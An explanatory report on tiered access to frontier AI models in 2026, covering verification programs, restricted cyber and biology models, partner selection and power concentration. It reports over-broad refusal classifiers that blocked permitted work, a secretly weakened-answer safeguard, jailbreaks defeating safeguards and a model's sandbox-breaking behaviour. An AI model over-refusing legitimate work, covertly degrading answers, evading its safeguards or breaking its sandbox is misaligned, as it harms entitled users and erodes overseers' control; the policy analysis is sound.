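# Tiered access to frontier AI models: limiting misuse and concentrating power

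## What are access tiers to AI models, and why do they affect both misuse and power?

An access tier is a class of users who get the same AI model, with the same safeguards, on the same date. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now sort their users into several tiers. In late 2026, the public can use Claude Fable 5.2, made by the American developer Anthropic. A vetted security team can also get Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos lacks some of the safeguards that limit Fable in cybersecurity and biology. A company with a Chinese majority owner cannot get either model.

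In this report, "safeguards" means the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers hold back their strongest models because the skill that helps a hospital's security staff find a hole in its network would help a ransomware gang find the same hole. But a rule that keeps the gang out usually keeps out many harmless people too, which shifts power to those who still have access.

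### Using a model without holding it

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer. Some companies publish their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. These are called open-weight models. Other companies keep the weights private and offer an API, an interface through which customers send requests over the internet. The model runs on computers that the provider controls, and customers receive only the answers.

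Tiers depend on the API. Every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can require a login, scan traffic, limit the number of queries, tighten its rules later or close an account. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. A provider loses these controls over users when it publishes the model as a file. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its makers worried about offensive output. Users who found substitute code online could then use the model without restriction, while the rest couldn't use it at all.

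Developers also cannot recall published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has a copy keeps it. Those people can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer cannot force a fix on them. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the remaining safeguards are mainly the checks that download sites and businesses building on the model choose to run. If a model is available only through an API, the provider can cut off access. Anthropic did so with Mythos 5 in 2026 and restored access for a set of US organizations after the US government approved it, according to notices on Anthropic's product page.

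A provider can control access to a model only while the model's weights stay private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after that first release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they doubt that AI data centers could withstand the best-resourced attackers. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights, by collecting the model's answers through the API and training another model on them, a method called distillation.

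### The ladder

From top to bottom, the classes of users look roughly like this in 2026:

1. The developer's own staff, who work with a model before outsiders do and sometimes with models that never leave the company (the subject of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025)).
2. Government testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test models independently of their developers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, draws on both bodies' tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic never opened to the public.
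3. Trusted partners, organizations that the developer picks to use a model before, or instead of, general release. Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave them Mythos Preview for defensive security work.
4. Verified users, who apply and show who they are and what they do. OpenAI runs such a scheme under the name Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of its own since October 2026.
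5. The public, which gets the general release with its full safeguards.
6. Excluded countries and companies. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places such as China, wherever those firms operate.

The tiers don't follow a strict order. A government tester gets a model to measure it, which is a narrower permission than a partner has. A government can also be in two tiers at once. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that more than 200 companies and governments had Mythos Preview by June 2026. Tiers can also merge, as when Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the highest level of its verification program in October.

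Some proposals sort models into tiers, unlike the tiers above, which sort people. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would let people use deliberately limited systems anonymously, ask them to register for stronger ones, and reserve frontier models for vetted organizations. The public would then have no frontier model, whereas the companies now give it one with tight safeguards.

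### Capability, safeguards and date

Access tiers can differ in what the model can do, how strictly safeguards limit it, and when access begins. Announcements often don't distinguish between the three.

At first, Mythos Preview differed from public models in capability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on software flaws in a controlled setting, it scored 57.2, by Mosk's account. Anthropic's best public model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 38.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. Members of the public could not have closed this gap by changing a model's settings.

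OpenAI's access tiers of May 2026 differed mostly in safeguards. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes GPT‑5.5‑Cyber as a version that the company trained mainly to be more permissive and did not expect to be much more capable. In one example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published security flaw. GPT‑5.5 refuses and offers defensive help unless the user is verified, in which case it builds the demonstration. If the verified user then asks to try it on a live server, GPT‑5.5 refuses, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber complies.

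A safeguard can be bypassed in a way that a missing capability can't, though the two look the same to a user whose request is refused. When the public and vetted tiers run on the same model, as with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block) can give an outsider some of what vetted users have. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. A company can close off this route by withholding the model itself, but the public then also loses the model's harmless uses.

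The access lag is the time between one tier's first use of a capability and the next tier's. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, when some partners had already been using it for several weeks. The public got Fable 5, a model in the same class, on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement and closer to three months after the partners' first use. For many security tasks the lag lasted longer, because Fable 5 passed high-risk questions on cybersecurity and biology to the older Opus 4.8.

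### From GPT-2 to the restricted releases of 2026

The practice goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI conceded that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

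OpenAI then began a staged release of four model sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) In May OpenAI published the second size and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security. By August four research organizations were working with the unreleased model, including Cornell University, which studied how easily synthetic text fools people. This was already a small trusted-partner tier. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while the public could not, a complaint that has recurred since.

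GPT-2 offers only weak evidence about whether withholding a model prevents misuse or is unnecessary. When OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but until then the public had only had access to smaller versions, and the company admitted that it could not see every threat. OpenAI was losing control of the technology anyway, since by August it had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

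OpenAI changed how it released its models in June 2020, when it put GPT-3 behind an API and approved customers and their uses one by one. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, small firms could not run such large models themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by adjusting access, which nobody can do once a model is open source.

Shevlane turned this practice into a theory and named it structured access. It means controlling users' interaction with a system to prevent them from doing harm with it and from modifying or copying it to escape the controls. GPT-3 is an early example. GPT-2 does not fit the definition because anyone who received the weights could use them however they liked. Model size was also a crude filter, since the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. Shevlane also foresaw that an API could allow "tiered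 access for different types of actors".

Structured access was meant to keep dangerous uses out of reach. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) added the more ambitious aim of giving cyber defenders a deliberate lead over attackers, and proposed three policies: promote access, manage it, or deny it by default. Project Glasswing put something close to this into practice the following spring. The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likened the project to the GPT-2 affair and saw elements of a publicity stunt in both. The comparison is fair about the publicity but less fair about the danger, because testers from two governments independently found the jump in hacking ability, and because the 2026 partners had the specific job of finding and repairing flaws in their own software during the delay.

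### What would count as misuse, and as a gain in power

Misuse is easier to define than power. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as intentionally using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm. Evidence of it consists of harmful acts that a model demonstrably helped with, such as break-ins, frauds or attempts to build a weapon. Blocked requests and banned accounts are easier to count, but they are evidence only of attempts. Judging whether a tier prevented misuse requires comparing the harm that occurred with the harm that wider access would have caused. If an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model, denying them access to a restricted one prevents little harm.

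Concentration of power is harder to measure than misuse. A survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes it as a concentration of power and resources in certain groups, "especially those with access to or ownership of powerful AI systems", but this description doesn't specify what to measure. A usable definition is a lasting shift of economic, political or military power to a few people, firms or governments. The evidence would be a small group whose share of something countable (sales, contracts, seats where decisions get made, military reach) rises because of its access and stays higher after everyone else has the same capability. If the share doesn't stay higher, the group only had a head start. One expert in the survey pointed to the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500. That share can be measured, but it would be hard to trace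 to anyone's access rules.

If the maker of a tool that finds software flaws gives it only to a dozen large software companies, criminals cannot use it to look for unpatched flaws, and those companies can fix their own first. But a competitor without access goes on selling products with flaws that the tool would have found. Mosk measured the effects of a very similar arrangement after Glasswing began. Relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, the partner firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the additional ones. Independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws and also had no access, found fewer in the partners' code and moved on to other companies' products. These results are good evidence that the partners used their head start, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks the restriction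 prevented, because nobody saw what criminals would have done with the tool.

In that example, "power" refers to gains by different parties. The firm selling access gains revenue and customers who come to depend on it. Axios described selective access as a way for Anthropic and OpenAI to earn money from models they considered too risky to sell openly. But a company that sells to a few hundred organizations gives up the mass market, and Anthropic began by promising its partners up to $100 million in free use.

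A user with privileged access benefits from whatever the model does better than rivals' tools. In this case the benefit is safer software, but it could also be faster research or products that others cannot match. Its value depends on how long rivals wait for access and whether the user can turn a few months' lead into a lasting advantage.

Whoever decides who can access a model gains power even without selling or using it, because others now need their approval. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Under the rules of its verification program, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access it has granted. The rules list a customer's legal environment and military or police clients among the reasons for caution. Anthropic shares this power with the US government at the program's highest level, where they review every new organization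 together.

In 2022, Shevlane responded to the worry about centralized power by arguing that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He also argued that publishing the weights would not spread this power, because it would let each user use the technology freely but give them no say over how others use it. This is right but incomplete, because users who hold the weights also cannot be cut off, and the fear of being cut off gives whoever controls access much of their influence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described the same fear among outside auditors, who might soften their findings about a model to keep their early access to it, and proposed that a neutral board decide who gets access.

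## How do AI companies check who a user is and decide what the user may do?

AI companies look at who sent a request as well as its text, because the text often doesn't show what the answer is for. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how, might ask a model to write a working attack on a known flaw in a client's server. A ransomware gang might send the same request word for word. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a milder example: a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to patch the code or to attack somebody who runs it.

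### One request, from sign-up to suspension

At OpenAI, an individual who wants looser safeguards on cybersecurity work must be an adult, pay for an eligible plan and register a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy to another machine. The key makes it harder for a criminal who would fail the vetting to hijack the account of someone who passed.

The next step is the identity check. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used an outside company, Persona, for this, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic asks for a physical government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and business registration number. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

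An ID check establishes little more than a name, so testers must also describe their security work when they apply, and provide evidence of it for the higher tiers. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days for its lowest tier and two weeks for the next, though high demand has recently made the wait for the second tier longer.

Approval alone doesn't give most organizations looser safeguards. At OpenAI, an administrator must also enable them for particular employees or projects, and they apply only to requests for which the user has turned them on. This keeps the looser safeguards out of products such as the organization's customer chatbot, where OpenAI forbids their use.

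When the tester sends the request, a separate AI system called a classifier estimates whether it belongs to a dangerous category. The model is also trained to refuse dangerous requests, so either the classifier or the model can block it. The tester may get a full answer, a refusal, or an answer from a weaker model. Verification makes the safeguards more lenient on some topics but does not switch them off.

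AI companies also monitor use after a model has answered. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests. People then review what the automated systems flag. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support this review, so Anthropic offers its cyber program there only to organizations it has exempted from data retention.

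Users can lose access for reasons other than misuse. For example, OpenAI may withdraw approval from an individual who turns off the required account security. Turning it back on doesn't restore the approval, so the user has to apply again.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started the program as a pilot on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT‑5.3‑Codex, its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time. The company had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and added classifiers to watch for suspicious activity. It expected both safeguards to hinder honest developers, so verified users would face fewer obstacles. Researchers who needed still more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive work. It wanted defenders to start early because it expected many cyber-capable models,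 some open-weight, to become widely available soon.

In April OpenAI gave the program its own model, GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 trained further to refuse fewer security tasks. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026), it could also do binary reverse engineering, which is examining a compiled program for flaws or malware without the source code. At the same time, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the program to thousands of verified professionals. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organizations to sign up, mostly banks and large technology and security companies, and said the US and UK government testing institutes had the model too.

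GPT‑5.5‑Cyber followed on May 7 as the most permissive of three levels of access. The middle level was ordinary GPT‑5.5 with fewer refusals, though OpenAI still blocked requests to steal credentials, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. OpenAI told individuals with access to its most permissive models to use stronger login protection from June 1, and let organizations attest that they already had it.

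By August the program was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, which now had two tiers, according to Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026). The new restricted model, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests in an OpenAI evaluation, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT‑5.6 Sol, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Most of that gap probably comes from refusals rather than skill, because a refused request counts as not completed. The newest restricted model seems to differ in skill as well. OpenAI's launch post of November 5, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, calls it a "major leap in security research" and says the company trained it to stay within the limits a researcher sets.

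At the end of November 2026 the levels looked like this:

| Level | Who can get it | What they must show | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | An ordinary account | Standard safeguards on general models, no Cyber models |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organizations and governments | Individuals: ID, age, paid plan and hardware key. Organizations: who they are, their security capabilities and planned work | Fewer refusals on GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna and older models |
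| Daybreak Red | Businesses, with rare exceptions for individuals | As for organizations in Blue, with a review for advanced testing work | Fewer refusals on all supported general models, including GPT‑6.2 Astra, and access to GPT‑5.6 Cyber |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | Red organizations that OpenAI approves separately | An additional security setup, including a list of permitted network addresses | GPT‑6 Cyber |

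A researcher who works alone can therefore pass every check open to individuals and still face standard safeguards on GPT‑6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to the Blue tier. Until then, employees of approved companies can do security work with Astra that equally skilled freelancers cannot.

Besides the risk of misuse, OpenAI's criteria include the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which a bank or a large security vendor can demonstrate more easily than a newcomer can. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

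### Anthropic's one model in two forms

Anthropic doesn't train a separate cyber model, since Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards. At their launch on June 9, 2026, Fable's classifiers sent three kinds of request to the older Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A notice told the user about the switch. (Three days later a US export-control order took both models offline for a time.)

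A weaker answer is usually more useful than a refusal, and Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. But that figure covers people with very different jobs. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, so a biologist might rarely have used Fable at work, while an accountant might never have noticed the safeguard.

Anthropic admitted that it had made the classifiers too broad so it could release the model quickly, and it has since narrowed them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the November version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. If that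 is right, most of the biology requests that Fable blocked in June were ones Anthropic later considered acceptable.

Mythos has become much easier to get. In the spring, Anthropic chose the users itself through Project Glasswing. Under the rules of October 2026, an independent bug hunter with a paid plan and a passport can apply for Defense Access, the lowest tier of the Cyber Verification Program. This tier covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds writing exploits and running authorized break-in tests, but only organizations can apply for it, for up to 75 users each. Specialized Access allows 25 users and is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. All three tiers include Mythos, so knowing that someone uses Mythos is no longer enough to know exactly which safeguards apply. Anthropic prohibits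 extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier.

Applicants for Anthropic's Red Team tier must attest that they run background checks and use organization-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. They must also show a track record. An established testing firm can do this with one public proof, such as a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the standard public catalog of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. If an applicant qualifies for a lower tier, Anthropic grants that access while it reviews the rest of the application.

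### The safeguard that users could not see

At first, Anthropic had Fable give less effective help with building frontier AI, such as designing training systems or AI chips, without notifying users. It disclosed this in the system card, a 319-page safety document published with the model (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Distillation attempts, by contrast, fell back openly to Opus 4.8 from the start.

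Researchers protested, and Anthropic changed its policy within days. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on June 11 that users would now see when a flagged request fell back to Opus 4.8, and that API customers would be told why. A spokesperson said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff."

Anthropic dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction. It restricted this kind of work to avoid speeding up the development of AI by AI, to enforce its ban on using Claude to build competing models, and to keep foreign adversaries from improving their chips. The ban on competing models also protects Anthropic's business, which makes the restriction harder to judge than a block on malware.

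Keeping a limit secret makes it harder to get around, because people trying to do so can't easily tell which wording worked. But the harm to honest users outweighed this benefit. A researcher who got a poor answer would not know whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had weakened it, and so could not contest the restriction.

### A similar program for biology

Biology has the same dual-use problem as cybersecurity. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of the outer shell of viruses that deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models outperformed specialized protein models without specific training for the task. The skill is useful for developing therapies, but Anthropic warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

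In June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. By November, the plan had grown into a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This program is separate from the cyber program, so a company that passes the cyber check gets no extra help with biology. A vaccine researcher has little need for a model that writes exploits, and keeping the programs separate limits what someone could do with one stolen account. Scientists outside the program benefited considerably from the August changes to Fable, but Constantin reported that Anthropic still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

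### Countries and owners

AI companies can reject applicants because of their location or who owns their employer, regardless of the quality of the application. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, but people in excluded regions can still use ChatGPT with its standard safeguards. Anthropic goes further and bans majority-Chinese-owned companies from using any of its models.

For its cyber program, Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, its military or police clients, and the risk that somebody diverts the model's capabilities to other uses or compels the organization to hand over access. Anthropic doesn't give a list of countries or a score for these factors, so an applicant can't predict the result.

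These rules address a risk that an identity check can't, which is that an honest engineer with a genuine passport may have to obey a government that demands the login. But the rules also exclude people because of what others might force them to do, even if they can show a record of good conduct. Ownership is also hard to verify. A registration number leads to a company's official record, but in many countries that record doesn't show who ultimately controls the company through a chain of holding firms.

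### A framework for choosing the tier

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that proposed giving cyber defenders a deliberate lead, outlined a procedure called differential access for making these decisions. The institute argues that if developers consider only how a capability might be abused, defenders will go without it while attackers find a substitute.

The developer first assesses what the model can do for attack and for defense, including what others could build on top of it. It then sets a goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source software, and looks for defenders who can help reach it. The framework rates defenders on their maturity, meaning whether they can use the model securely and well, and on their criticality, meaning how much other people depend on them. The developer then chooses among three approaches:

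- **Promote access:** for lower-risk capabilities, the developer opens the model widely and may pay or help important defenders to adopt it. This also makes sense when open-weight models are already as good.
- **Manage access:** for medium risks and some higher ones, the developer verifies users, controls what each of them can do, and gives priority to those whose work protects others, such as software suppliers.
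- **Deny by default:** for the most dangerous capabilities, only a few carefully vetted defenders get access. In the extreme case nobody does except the developer and governments.

In general, defenders need to be more mature to get access to a more capable model. Developers can mix the approaches, applying different ones to different users of the same model. Anthropic's handling of Mythos resembles a move from denial by default in April 2026 to managed access in October.

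The institute acknowledges that adversaries can get around managed access by using open models slightly behind the frontier, stealing a better one or building their own. It also says that managed access takes a lot of administration and may need new technical controls, and that denying access by default slows the spread of defensive benefits as well as dangers.

Maturity is also an awkward criterion. A hospital with outdated computers and no security staff may need help more than a bank does, yet it is less able to use a powerful model safely. For such cases, the institute proposes that whoever controls the model could test other organizations' defenses for them, without giving them access to it. Companies have since built similar services. Anthropic lets approved security firms run its models for customers, who receive reports and never send a prompt. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities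 of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the model inside its own security product.

The framework is deliberately flexible and has no numerical thresholds, so two developers could apply it to the same model, reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed it. It is useful for planning but gives outsiders little basis for holding a company to account.

### What a good check still gets wrong

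Suppose 100,000 people apply to a trusted-access program and 100 of them are malicious. If the check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest, it stops 90 malicious applicants, admits 10 and refuses 1,998 legitimate users.

Of the 2,088 applicants the check refuses, only about 4% are malicious, which is about 22 honest people refused for each attacker stopped. This happens because honest applicants outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among honest applicants produces many wrongful refusals.

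The check still makes the pool of users safer, since 1 in 1,000 applicants is malicious but only about 1 in 9,800 approved users is. How much this helps depends on the kind of harm. If each attacker breaks into a few companies, keeping out 90 of the 100 attackers prevents most of the damage. If a single attacker could use the model to cause a catastrophe, admitting 10 may be nearly as bad as admitting all 100.

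A company could make the check stricter, but it would then turn away more legitimate users for each additional attacker it stopped. Suppose the stricter check catches 99% of malicious applicants and refuses 10% of the others. It stops nine more attackers and turns away 7,992 more legitimate users, or 888 for each additional attacker.

The 2% is also an average, and the check would refuse some groups more often than others. For example, 5,000 of the honest applicants might work alone or in very small firms. If the check refused 30% of them, or 1,500 people, and about 0.5% of the other honest applicants, its overall error rate would still be 2%.

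The companies' requirements suggest who would be excluded. Independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them and generally can't apply for the higher tiers. A new testing firm may not have been registered for a year or may lack a second certified tester. Anthropic rejects expired, digital and temporary paper IDs, which could exclude a refugee or someone whose passport is being renewed. OpenAI's hardware key requirement adds an expense, and some models of key don't qualify. Since both companies ask for similar proof, a person who fails at one may well fail at the other.

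An appeal could correct mistakes of fact, such as a blurry photo, a mismatched company name or an innocent project that looked suspicious. The company can also cause such mistakes. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users after it fixed a fault in its verification process. It apologized and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

OpenAI's ordinary procedure leaves little room for correction. Some users get another attempt, but support staff cannot overrule a decision or give details about the checks behind it, and *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions to the general ID check. Anthropic is more flexible. People who have used up their attempts can ask for a review, and those rejected by its cyber program can reapply after seven days. In both cases, Anthropic reviews its own decision.

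Attackers can also appeal a refusal. Suppose that, in the example, everyone who was refused appeals, and reviewers admit 80% of the legitimate users but mistakenly admit 10% of the attackers. About 1,600 more legitimate users get in, along with nine more attackers, which raises the number of attackers admitted from 10 to 19. That trade-off may be acceptable for a tier that unlocks malware analysis but not for one that unlocks attacks on power grids.

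An appeal doesn't help people whom the rules exclude on purpose. If a researcher lives where OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak, a second reviewer would also refuse access, because the first reviewer applied the rule correctly.

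## How were the partners for restricted models chosen, and what did they gain?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, most organizations could not apply for access. The company had already chosen about 50 users through Project Glasswing and had not published criteria for choosing them. The program later grew to about 200 members and then merged into the application system described above.

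### The first 50

Anthropic named eleven outside partners at launch. They were Apple, Google, Microsoft and the cloud company Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic didn't name them in the announcement.

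Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company did not yet have safeguards that would stop outsiders from using this skill for attacks. In a few weeks of testing, the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic expected other models to reach this level soon, so it wanted the makers of widely used software to repair their code first.

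The partners got up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if shared equally. After that they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organizations: $2.5 million for two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. The cash was worth much less than the credits, but recipients could use it to pay people, and people who could check and fix flaws were soon in short supply.

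Anthropic said the partners' systems make up a very large part of the code that attackers everywhere can target. That is a sensible way to choose a small group of partners, since one repair to the Linux kernel can protect more people than repairs at a thousand small firms. But some partners also had a commercial stake in the model. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and investors feared that AI would reduce demand for them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that shares in both firms and five other security companies fell between 5% and 11% in March, after Fortune revealed that the model existed. Both firms protect many networks, which is reason enough to include them, but Zscaler and SentinelOne, whose shares also fell, were not among the named partners.

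### Lobbying, and 150 more members

Open-source maintainers could ask for access through an existing Anthropic program. Most others had to persuade the company directly, which helps explain the two months of lobbying that Axios reported. Security vendors wanted to use the model in their products, and infrastructure operators wanted it to defend their own systems. Anthropic has not published how many organizations it turned down or why. This informal process probably favored organizations that already had a contact at the company.

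On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries after consulting its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group had underrepresented the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors, and promised to prioritize safety testers, among others, in later rounds.

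For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company that writes control software for hundreds of water utilities might reach that number, but a single city's water utility would not, however badly it needed help. Choosing partners this way also tends to favor large companies, because market leaders usually make the software that 100 million people depend on. A smaller competitor with equally buggy code would have to wait, even if Anthropic had no wish to favor its rival.

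New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to get access. The company did not list these in June, but its October conditions for its highest tier give some idea of what they were. Those conditions include single sign-on, background checks, managed devices with malware protection, and limits on outgoing network traffic. A rural hospital may have none of these measures, most of which a large bank already has.

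Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. Press reports and members' own announcements supply the names. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* lists the login company Okta and the Korean firms Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. BT was the first British company to join publicly, according to *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026). A few unnamed Indian organizations also joined, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. One reason for secrecy is that thieves could use a public list to decide whose accounts to steal, but without a list outsiders can't check whether the members fit the criterion.

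In August Anthropic was still adding members to Glasswing, now together with the US government and mainly from critical infrastructure. In October it moved the existing members into Specialized Access, while telling most infrastructure operators that they didn't need that tier. So a power company that joined Glasswing in June seems to have ended up in a higher tier than a similar company would probably get by applying now.

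Anthropic also charges less now, from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, about a third of what it set for Mythos Preview.

### What the partners found, and how much of it anyone fixed

By May 22, the partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's count. Most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla, which was also testing the model, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

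The partners found 10,000 flaws, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed. They clearly fixed some, as a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its patch counts to keep growing for some time. Mosk's comparison of the partners with firms that had no access is outside evidence that the increase was real.

The record of fixes is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic publishes the running totals on a dashboard, and on November 2 they stood as follows:

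| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged as possible | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws in the reports they received. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of those reports without an outside firm's review, so some may be false alarms. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%. Anthropic partly blamed timing and expected many more patches soon. More patches followed, but new reports arrived at least as fast. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the November total includes milder flaws and reports that were only days old.

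These totals deserve some caution because they cover other Claude models as well as Mythos, and a patch protects nobody until users install it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates. The security company VulnCheck had complained earlier that the dashboard still showed only 27 fixed flaws nearly three weeks after its launch, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 published advisories. VulnCheck also noticed that the ledger omitted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, the only one that Anthropic had identified by catalog number in April. The ledger now includes it.

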